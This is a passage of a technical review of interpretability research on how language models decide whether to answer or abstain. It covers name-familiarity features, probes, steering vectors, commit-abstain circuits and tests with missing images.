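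The best features worked for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One was active on real names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another was active on altered versions such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These features came from autoencoders trained on the pretrained base model, but they also affected the chat version. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature in the smaller chat model, it abstained on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to that feature's direction, abstention fell sharply. Strengthening the familiar-name feature reduced abstention only slightly overall, but made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

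This suggests that fine-tuning does not have to teach a model from scratch which names are familiar. The base model already separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but little leads it to write "I don't know". Fine-tuning could connect the existing signal to that reply. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when there was no chat formatting. In a chat, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

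Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature also made later attention heads, including those that normally retrieve facts about the name, attend less to it. Strengthening the feature may therefore make the model less able to answer as well as more inclined to abstain.

### A default of "can't answer"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name, in one word, the sport Michael Batkin plays, and built a graph tracing the first token of its apology. Features related to sport pushed towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards apologising. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant fed directly into this group, so it seems to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it further.

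When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball".

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues returned to the Batkin question and strengthened the "known answer" features. Claude then named a sport, apparently at random (chess in one case). The intervention only weakened the features that had been suppressing a guess, and gave the model no information about Batkin. Since the strengthened features normally indicate that the model knows the answer, this looks more like false confidence than a lower threshold for answering.

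In the opposite experiment, suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Anthropic calls it counter-intuitive that Claude declines by default. The evidence for this account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions worked only when they were much stronger than the features' ordinary activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

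### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

Recognising a person's name is a poor guide to whether a model can correctly answer a particular question about them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It abstained when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

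Several of the familiar-name features from the Jordan example were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues turned the familiar-name features down far enough, Claude declined to answer. Those features had responded to the person, but answering the question required knowing his publications.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied this kind of error on a larger scale in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). Their example is a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago, which it strongly associates with Obama. They blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) were associated.

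A probe on the final token's activations separated right answers from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. The probability of the answer scored 0.49 for associated errors, no better than guessing, and 0.86 for the others. Some of this overlap follows from the definition of associated errors, which rely on the name as right answers do. But the probe remained weak even when Cheang and colleagues trained it specifically on associated errors.

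The associated errors were concentrated among well-known subjects, making up about 29% of all errors for the most popular subjects (14 of 48) but about 1% for the least popular (1 of 95). A model's internal signals may therefore be least useful on the subjects people ask about most.

Training the model to abstain did not solve this problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined only 28% of questions with associated errors, about the same share as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

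### Do models use these features?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested Ferrando and colleagues' two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The features still distinguished known from unknown names, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. Strong steering of the unfamiliar-name feature also still raised abstention, from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names.

But that steering pushes the feature far beyond any value they observed on unedited questions. When they set it to a high value within its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Setting it to the extreme value used in steering, but only at the name's last token, raised abstention by 12 points.

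They also copied each feature's value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known names. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown names. Copying the unfamiliar-name feature reproduced 12% of that difference, or about 3 points, and copying the familiar-name feature reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at that position from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the familiar-name feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so the useful information at that position was outside that feature.

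Recognition could still affect abstention if it is spread across many features. Che and Li tested a broader direction, the average difference in activations between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the value of unknown ones along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but the reverse change removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. A general signal of familiarity can therefore affect abstention at ordinary strengths, although its role differs between models. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's (2026) replication on a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration and disabling several features increased hallucination.

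Abstaining is not the default in every model. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 296 questions about facts from before its training cutoff. It answered 156 of them wrongly and declined none. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about later events, so it seems to answer by default and abstain when there are signs that a question is too recent. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. Nguyen and colleagues describe a commit-abstain circuit in which a push towards answering builds up before any correction, which also appears to conflict with a default of abstaining.

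### Predicting success before the first token

Familiarity is only one possible signal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes to predict directly whether a model's upcoming answer would be right. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, training each probe on TriviaQA and testing it on other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text, without access to the model's activations. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models.

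| Test questions | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Llama 3.3 70B: text only | Mistral 7B: probe | Mistral 7B: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

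On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe in five of the six models. A good score on the training dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects something about the model. The probe did better than the classifier on new kinds of factual question, where the patterns the classifier had learned were less useful.

The probe failed on school maths problems, but models may still have such a signal for maths. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 on the same dataset for probes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The direction that predicts success in maths may differ from the one that predicts factual recall.

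Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt called for an answer. Those questions had the lowest probe scores, below the questions the models answered wrongly. This is consistent with the models abstaining only when their confidence was very low. However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted abstentions as wrong answers when they trained the probe, so the direction may partly reflect abstention itself.

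A model can also answer when such a signal is present. Ferrando and colleagues excluded every abstention and looked for features that predicted errors among the remaining answers. One feature in an earlier Gemma chat model, measured just before the answer began, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

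Other probes are trained to detect unanswerable questions, including questions about a passage that lacks the answer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), linear probes reached about 90% accuracy on data like their training data, compared with about 80% for the best single autoencoder features. Performance on other datasets varied widely. Several features and the probe did well on a set of equations, but few features did well on questions about celebrities. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) achieved better transfer by choosing a direction partly for its effect when used for steering. This direction did slightly worse than the best alternative on the dataset that alternative was trained on, but better across datasets. Steering along it made the model abstain.

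### Reading the model or reading the question

If a question asks about something nobody knows, its wording may be enough to show that it has no answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) uses the term "question-awareness" for the ability to spot such questions, and distinguishes it from "self-awareness", which depends on what the particular model knows. A probe can score well through question-awareness alone. Either ability could help a model abstain, but only self-awareness would help it decline a question that another model could answer.

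Kazei measured the difference by comparing each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, topic and expected difficulty. These classifiers detected whether a question concerned events after the training cutoff with 94–95% accuracy, because nearly all such questions named a year. We can therefore learn little about the model from the probe's 98% accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points the probes gained over the best text classifier on more informative tasks.

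| Model | Will it abstain or answer wrongly? | Will it be right? (PopQA) | Will it be right? (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +7.4 | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 | +24.9 | +21.3 |

Llama's activations greatly improved predictions of whether the model would answer correctly, while Qwen's helped much less. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model but gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. When Kazei tested the probes on other datasets without retraining them, Llama's kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while Qwen's and Gemma's did worse on average than that guess. Kazei suggests that Llama's post-training is responsible, since it included refusals for questions the model had confidently answered wrongly, but no experiment has isolated the effect of this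 stage.

Even a probe that beats the text classifiers may detect the reply the model is about to give rather than the reason for it. Kazei converted the abstention probe's direction in Qwen's last layer into token scores, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of the word "as". Qwen's abstentions nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe had largely learned to detect that opening.

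*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that classifiers using only wording scored close to chance on most datasets used to study whether models represent the truth of statements, so wording does not explain every result. But wording can still mislead in tests of transfer. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements about numbers got every "smaller than" statement wrong. A published probe of Llama-2-13B got only 7% of them right, so it may have relied on much the same cue.

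A model can also give a false answer despite having an internal signal of whether the question is answerable, which is known as a *representation-action gap*. Nguyen and colleagues found that the commit-abstain margin carried such a signal but still favoured answering on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions. That figure alone doesn't prove a gap, because a model that made full use of a weak signal would also make mistakes. The evidence is stronger when a probe distinguishes unanswerable questions better than the model's replies do.

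## Intervening on activations and components

Interventions test whether a model's internal signals affect its reply. Kumaran and colleagues added a single direction to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and changed its abstention rate by almost 60 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues searched ten models for individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks that make a model more likely to answer or abstain, then removed or amplified them.

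### Building a confidence vector

The steering experiment used the second-round prompt described earlier, which offers four answers to a factual question and a fifth option to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its choice. For each question that Gemma answered correctly, they calculated

m = (highest probability among the four answers) − (probability of abstaining),

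using recalibrated probabilities. They picked 25 questions from the 75 with the highest m and 25 from the 75 with the lowest. Each group had a similar mix of options 1 to 4, because otherwise the vector might have encoded a preference for one of those numbers. Subtracting the low group's average activations from the high group's gave a high-confidence vector, and reversing its sign gave a low-confidence one.

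They scaled the vector to 3% of the residual stream's length, multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, and added it at one layer at a time while Gemma responded to 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The table gives the averages for layers 30 to 40, and its last two rows are derived from the others.

| | Strongest low-confidence steering | Strongest high-confidence steering |
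|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy when answering | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers, out of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 13.7% | 43.1% |

The effect peaked at layer 31, halfway through the network's 62 layers.

Steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than it changed which questions Gemma answered. Gemma got 55.1% right in the first round, when it had to answer every question. If low-confidence steering had made it abstain at random, about 55% of its remaining answers would have been right, and only 59.2% were. Steering had a similar effect in Dong and colleagues' study of tool use.

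### Did steering change confidence or the decision?

A lower threshold and higher confidence on every question would both produce this result. To separate them, Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the intermediate quantities that change along with it. Their measure of shifted confidence was

M₁ = change in the highest answer probability − change in the abstention probability.

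M₂ measures how much steering shifts the decision rule. Two fitted curves relate the model's highest answer probability to its chance of abstaining, one with steering and one without, and M₂ is the gap between them at a given answer probability.

One extra unit of steering strength raised M₁ by 0.11, and each unit of M₁ changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15, so the effect through M₁ was the product, about −0.55. The effect through M₂ was −0.0038 × 56.6, or about −0.22. The total effect was −0.82, so shifted confidence accounts for 67% of it and the shifted rule for 26%. A direct effect of −0.32 remained. The three parts add up to more than the total because the logistic model is not linear. After controlling for question difficulty, the share for confidence was 71%.

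Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence and leaves the decision rule largely unchanged. But M₁, the change in the gap between the probability of abstaining and the probability of the best answer, can't separate confidence from the decision. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than the best answer. Anything that makes Gemma abstain more often, including a stricter threshold, has to change that gap, so M₁ is likely to account for a large share of steering's effect whatever steering does inside the network.

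The vector itself has the same problem, since it may encode a tendency to choose or avoid option 5 as well as a level of confidence. In the high group, Gemma gave the best answer an average probability of 64% and abstaining 12%. In the low group, the figures were 29% and 27%, so the two were almost equally likely. Of the 0.50 difference in m between the groups, 0.35 came from the best answer and 0.15 from the abstention option.

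Kumaran and colleagues took the activations from a prompt with an abstention option because they think a steering vector should come from the context in which it will be used. Elsewhere in the study, though, they choose not to use confidence measured under an instructed threshold because they think it already reflects the decision.

Two details favour the confidence interpretation. Gemma answered all 50 questions used to build the vector, so the vector does not simply contrast answers with abstentions. The effect also peaked long before the layers that produce the final scores. A cleaner test would build the vector from activations in the first round, when Gemma had no option to abstain, and add it in the second. If abstention still fell by a similar amount, the evidence for this interpretation would be much stronger.

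### A direction that detects but does not steer

The distinction between a signal and a push towards certain words matters in practice. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The researchers then computed the difference between the average activations for the two kinds, much as in the Gemma 3 experiment. Adding this direction during generation made Gemma refuse less often and invent more.

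Directions built from the model's output weights worked better. One raised the scores of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and lowered those of confident ones such as "The". It cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real questions. A direction aimed at refusal words such as "cannot" had a stronger effect, although it detected invented names poorly.

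The angle between this refusal direction and the cautious-openings direction was about 83°, where 90° would mean they had nothing in common. Turning the cautious-openings direction 15° towards the refusal direction made Gemma refuse 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones, while it wrongly refused 1.8% of questions about real things. A direction can therefore steer well because it makes the words of a refusal more likely, whether or not it encodes information about what the model knows.

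The perfect detection score is less impressive because a name like Norlandia sounds invented. Before any layer had processed the name, the length of its input vector alone classified 83% of the questions correctly. Galeone and colleagues reply that their signals also separated obscure real things from common ones, which a cue for invented-sounding names would not explain.

### What the activations contain before the answer

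Kumaran and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict Gemma 3's answer probability and stated confidence from its first-round activations at the last token before the answer. At layer 37, the probes explained 58% of the variation in answer probability and 39% in stated confidence.

The activations contained more information than either measure. Adding them as predictors alongside answer probability explained another 27% of the variation in stated confidence, and adding them alongside stated confidence explained another 45% of the variation in answer probability. Neither measure added more than 0.3% to what the activations explained. This is evidence that both measures derive from a richer internal state. That state seems to form as Gemma processes the options, since probes at the last token of the question, before any option had appeared, could not predict either measure.

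The same activations also helped predict which questions Gemma would decline in the second round. Even after the researchers removed what both confidence measures could predict, the activations separated later abstentions from later answers with an AUROC of 0.77. Question difficulty and topic explained little of this separation.

Kumaran and colleagues do not establish what this extra signal is. It could be a part of confidence that neither measure captures, or an early leaning towards abstaining that is present even when abstaining isn't an option. If it is a leaning, the steering vector probably includes it. The signal doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer. A probe trained to predict correctness reached only 0.59, and the part of its score that the confidence measures did not explain was useless for predicting abstention (0.51).

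### Splitting the margin

Nguyen and colleagues start from the output and work backwards. Their commit-abstain margin compares the highest-scoring token that opens an answer with the highest-scoring token that opens an abstention. The abstention list has 17 tokens, including "Unfortunately", "Unknown", "Cannot" and "I". They collected these tokens from the ten models' openings on a separate set of unanswerable questions, and paid annotators to check them. Every other token in the vocabulary counts as the start of an answer.

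The list is crude, since "I believe the answer is" would count as an abstention. Such errors must be rare on these datasets, because the sign of the margin nearly always matched the full reply.

If u_c and u_a are the output vectors of the two leading tokens, a component's contribution to the margin is the part of its output that lies along their difference:

v_k = (u_c − u_a) · c_k,

where c_k is what head or block k adds to the residual stream at the last position. The margin is the sum of all these contributions and a fixed term for biases and the input embedding:

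Δ = κ + Σ v_k.

In the main example, the unanswerable question mentioned at the beginning, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25. Late components pushed towards abstaining but did not outweigh the earlier push towards answering. Suppose, for illustration, that everything before the late layers added up to +6 and the late components to −2.75, giving the total of +3.25. For the model to abstain, the late components would have to add up to less than −6, over twice their actual contribution. Sampling would seldom produce an abstention. If the two leading tokens were the only possible ones, Qwen would abstain 1/(1 + exp(3.25)), or about 4%, of the time at temperature 1.

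Nguyen and colleagues publish the individual contributions for two other questions. One is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset labels it unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, with a margin of +7.94. The feed-forward block in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27. The largest negative contribution, −2.73, came from the feed-forward block in the last layer. If nothing else changed, removing the direct contribution of the layer 19 block would have lowered the margin to −0.33, and the model would have narrowly abstained.

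The other question asks whose leading figures had mostly returned, and its passage says that many of Labour's leading figures had lost their seats in a Scottish election. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's had not returned. This counts as a false commitment, although the reply is true and arguably corrects the false premise. The 20 largest contributions from the circuit summed to −5.22, but the margin was +1.37, so the other components and the fixed terms must have added about 6.6 points towards answering.

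### Finding the circuit with gates

Direct contributions don't show what would happen if a component were missing, because later components respond to earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore adapted a method from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025). The method multiplies each attention head's output by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). Training adjusts only the gates, not the model's weights.

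In the original method, the gates learn to improve the model's predictions on some task. Nguyen and colleagues added gates for feed-forward blocks and gave them a different goal, which was to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones:

loss = −average of (s × Δ), with s = +1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones.

A gate might end up open because its component matters or because nothing pushed it shut. To tell these cases apart, the researchers continued the training in two runs, one with a constant pressure to open every gate and one with a constant pressure to close them. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed shut despite the pressure to open. A component was irrelevant if its gate followed the pressure.

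They applied this to ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three datasets:

- KUQ, with questions about unsolved problems and future events
- SQuAD 2.0, with plausible questions that the accompanying passage does not answer
- MuSiQue, with multi-step questions and one supporting document removed

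To save computation, they gated only the 72 to 87 most promising components in each model, and kept those that received the same label in at least eight of ten runs. The circuits contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's heads and feed-forward blocks, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter of the components in the circuits were feed-forward blocks. Gating four times as many candidates in three of the models added at most two components of each type, so the screening step doesn't explain why the circuits are small. On average, the circuit's contributions and the fixed terms together reproduced the sign of the margin on 88% of test questions.

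Other sets of components might perform the same function. When Nam and colleagues applied the original method to Llama 3 models, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, but only a small fraction did so in every run. They concluded that these models contain several partly overlapping circuits for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

### When each push arrives

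Nguyen and colleagues then added up the contributions layer by layer. On unanswerable questions, the running total rose until about 80% of the way through the network, whether or not the model went on to abstain. It then fell sharply on questions the model declined, but kept rising until about 90% on those it answered. The labelled components appeared in a similar order, and by 70% of the way through, an average of 2.5 commitment-promoting components had appeared for every abstention-promoting one.

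They conclude that models give false answers because the push towards answering builds up first and the correction is too late and too weak. The false commitment rate averaged 27%, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

But the models made the opposite mistake just as often. The margin was negative on an average of 29% of answerable questions, and on 74% of Llama 3.1 8B's answerable questions from MuSiQue. By the formulas given earlier, these averages imply a sensitivity of about 1.15 and a criterion of about +0.03, which is almost no overall lean. If weak correction were the main problem, the models should lean towards answering, so their errors seem to come more from poor discrimination between answerable and unanswerable questions.

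The timing doesn't consistently match the errors either. In Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, the abstention-promoting components came later, by an average of 13% and 14% of the network's depth. The difference was only 2% in Gemma 3 4B, which had the most false commitments of all ten models. Three models are too few to rule out a connection, but late abstention can't be the main reason for Gemma 3 4B's false commitments.

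### Removing components

Nguyen and colleagues tested the labels by removing each group of components and counting how many of 1,500 new questions switched between "cannot tell" and an asserted answer. The last column gives the change in how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Group removed | Changed from abstaining to answering | Changed from answering to abstaining | Change in AUROC |
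|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

In the first row, removing the abstention-promoting group reduced abstention, as its label implies, but two models account for most of the effect. In Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, the removal turned abstentions into answers on 53% and 45% of all questions. In the other eight models, about 9% of questions changed from abstention to answer and about 9% changed the other way.

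In the second row, removing components that supposedly promote answering made nine of the ten models answer more. Nguyen and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that these components keep answerable and unanswerable questions separate.

The way the gates work suggests a more specific explanation. Training opens a gate if the component's contribution to the margin is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whatever its sign. For example, a component might contribute −0.3 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards abstaining on both, but more strongly when abstaining is right. Because this helps separate the two kinds of question, its gate stays open and it gets the label "commitment-promoting". Removing it raises the margin by 0.3 on answerable questions and by 2 on unanswerable ones, which turns abstentions into answers and makes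 the two kinds of question harder to tell apart. The second row shows both effects.

The appendix to *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* gives an example of the reverse case, in which the procedure labels a component abstention-promoting even though it pushes towards answering on both kinds of question. The component contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones.

Nam and colleagues' original terms, "facilitating" and "interfering", describe the groups better because they refer to the task the gates learn, which here is telling the two kinds of question apart. Without the facilitating components, the models did worse at this task, as expected. Without the interfering ones, they should have done better but did very slightly worse. Reporting the average sign of each component's contribution would show how many of the labels are misleading.

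Damage to the model could also contribute. Since only 17 tokens count as abstentions, a damaged model that begins its reply with an odd word will usually count as answering. Removing the same number of random components lowered the AUROC by 0.069, so general damage explains less than half of the lost separation.

### Amplifying components

Nguyen and colleagues also tried multiplying a group's output instead of removing the group. The table shows the average effect of tripling the output. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

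| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.6% | 32.0% | 1.00 | +0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% | 1.01 | −0.30 |
| Abstention-promoting × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% | 1.07 | +0.32 |

Here both groups have the effects their names suggest, perhaps because a few strong components dominate each group when amplified. The effects are nearly equal and opposite, so at this strength the abstention-promoting components are no weaker than the others. Like steering Gemma 3, the intervention changed how likely the models were to answer but hardly affected how well they distinguished the two kinds of question.

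Amplifying the commitment-promoting group by factors of 10 to 1,000 brought false abstentions close to zero in most models, but amplifying the abstention-promoting group by the same factors never eliminated false commitments. At such strengths the amplified output dominates the residual stream, and Nguyen and colleagues take the result to show what each component does by itself. They infer that the abstention signals are too weak to guarantee an abstention.

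The definition of the margin may explain this difference. A model whose activations are swamped could produce almost any token, and nearly all tokens count as answers. In Qwen 3.5 4B, tripling the abstention-promoting group cut false commitments from 38.0% to 14.7%, but multiplying it by 100 returned the rate to 38.0%. That looks more like a model that has stopped working normally than one with a weak abstention signal. Amplifying random components by the same factors would test this.

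### A classifier that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network that used the contributions of the circuit's components to classify questions as answerable or unanswerable. It correctly classified the Qwen question with a margin of +3.25 as unanswerable.

Across the ten models and three datasets, the classifier was right on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, so the choice of components matters. Simple logistic regression on the circuit improved accuracy by 10.6 points, most of the classifier's 12.2-point gain. The contributions therefore contain information that is lost when the model adds them into a single margin.

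Most of the improvement came from the model answering more of the answerable questions, as false abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published accuracy implies that false commitments fell from 29.6% to about 24.5%, a modest reduction for a method aimed at hallucination.

The gain also depended on the type of question. Accuracy rose by about 22 points on KUQ, from 70.7% to 92.3%, but by only 8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7 on MuSiQue. The wording of questions about unsolved problems and future events often indicates that they have no answer, as Kazei found for questions that named a recent year. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their classifier with one given only the text, so some of the gain on KUQ may come from wording. The classifier improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets not used in its training.

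The researchers restrict their claims to unanswerable questions and instruction-tuned models. They note that the token list covers common ways of abstaining but not all of them, and that the margin is measured before the reply begins, so it gives little information about models that change course partway through. They describe the circuit as a group of components with a joint effect and do not explain what each one computes.

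### Two accounts of the switch

Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as abstaining by default until familiarity suppresses that default. In Nguyen and colleagues' account, answering instead builds up first and abstention fails to reverse it.

The two studies asked different kinds of questions, which could explain much of this. Lindsey and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues asked about particular people and works, where a familiar name is a useful but imperfect clue. In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, familiarity is almost irrelevant, since a passage about Scottish politics can mention many well-known parties and still lack the answer. If familiar names suppress abstention there too, the abstention signal would look too weak, as Nguyen and colleagues report.

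Differences between models are a less complete explanation. Kazei found that the default differs between Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, but Nguyen and colleagues found the same order of components in Llama 3.2 3B as in the newer Qwen models. Without the abstention-promoting group, 53% of questions switched to an answer in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with only 7% in Qwen 3.5 4B. Llama's abstentions may depend on a few components that actively produce them.

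Neither account easily explains the results for Gemma 2 2B. The model invented answers to about 70% of Galeone and colleagues' questions about non-existent things, which doesn't look like a strong default of declining. Galeone and colleagues also strengthened a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times without changing how often the model refused, although Ferrando and colleagues had made the same model abstain on nearly all questions by strengthening a different feature. Galeone and colleagues' feature was in layer 22 of 26, while Ferrando and colleagues' was in the middle layers, so the later change may have left too few layers to respond to it.

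The same process would look different under the two methods. Suppose that an early component recognises a name and switches off features that would later have promoted "I can't". An attribution graph traces this suppression from one feature to the next. Nguyen and colleagues' split of the margin counts only what each component adds directly to the final scores, so the early component would appear to contribute almost nothing, and a late component would seem weak even though an earlier one had disabled it. Kumaran and colleagues' steering also had its largest effect in the middle layers, well before the running totals for answers and abstentions separate, which fits an early signal that controls what later components add to the scores.

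The accounts still differ on what a model does when it has no evidence either way. If it abstains by default, the late push towards abstaining should already be active, and familiarity should remove it. If it answers by default, that push should be absent until something in the question triggers it.

Researchers could test this on an open model with questions that vary the familiarity of a name and, separately, whether the accompanying passage contains the answer. They would first measure the model's confidence without giving it the option to abstain. They would then replace the name's activations with an average over many names, familiar and unfamiliar, and record the contributions of the late components that push towards abstaining. Finally, they would add the familiarity signal from a matched question at its ordinary strength, as Che and Li did.

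If the model abstains by default, the late contributions should be strong with the averaged name and shrink when the familiarity signal arrives, even if the passage lacks the answer. If it answers by default, they should be weak with the averaged name and grow only when the passage lacks the answer, whoever it is about. Running the test on Llama, Qwen and Gemma would also show whether the default depends on the developer's training.

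## Experiments with images: when the visual evidence is missing

When a question is about an image, researchers can delete, crop, blur or swap the image while keeping the question the same, and see whether the reply changes. If the model still answers without the visual evidence, its answer must come from the wording of the question or from what it learned in training. Researchers can't remove the evidence for a remembered fact in this way, because it is somewhere in the model's weights.

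Images also make it easier to check whether a question's wording reveals that it has no answer, a problem in many of the text experiments. Researchers can train one classifier on the questions alone and another on the images alone. If neither does better than chance, a model probably has to compare the question with the image to tell whether the question has an answer.

### No image at all

The simplest test is to ask a model about an image it never received. OpenAI describes one such test in *Introducing GPT-5*, its 2025 launch announcement. The company removed every image from the prompts of CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

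OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may become overconfident because they learn to earn rewards in training. This fits the evidence on correctness rewards. But comparing o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI lists as its successor, can't confirm the explanation, because the two models probably differ in much more than their rewards.

Models can answer some benchmark questions about images from the text alone. The Decoder describes an experiment in which GPT-5.1, a later model, received visual questions without their images. It scored higher when the prompt didn't mention the missing image than when the researchers told it to guess. Perhaps a model that proceeds as if it had seen the image makes fuller use of clues in the text. The researchers conclude that current benchmarks can't show whether a model used the image or worked out the answer from the text. On such a benchmark,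 grading answers only as right or wrong can reward a model for answering questions about an image it never received.

A model should easily notice when a question comes without an image, but it is harder to notice that an image lacks one particular detail.

### Hidden, degraded and contradictory evidence

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made answerable questions unanswerable in 22 ways. The original questions came from MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions with images, and from a benchmark about long documents with charts and tables. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL on the resulting set of 1,137 answerable and 942 unanswerable questions.

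With an ordinary prompt, the models rarely abstained. GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of the unanswerable exam questions and 2.0% of the unanswerable document questions, and Claude on 1.2% and 17.0%. GPT-5 seldom gave a confident answer about a missing chart, but it nearly always answered when the material it had didn't settle the question.

Adding an instruction that warned of consequences for wrong answers made the models abstain much more often. With the warning, GPT-5 abstained on 37.2% of the unanswerable exam questions and 53.5% of the unanswerable document questions, and Claude abstained on 41.7% and 71.2%. Accuracy on answerable questions changed much less. The largest drop was 6.5 points, for GPT-5 on the exam questions.

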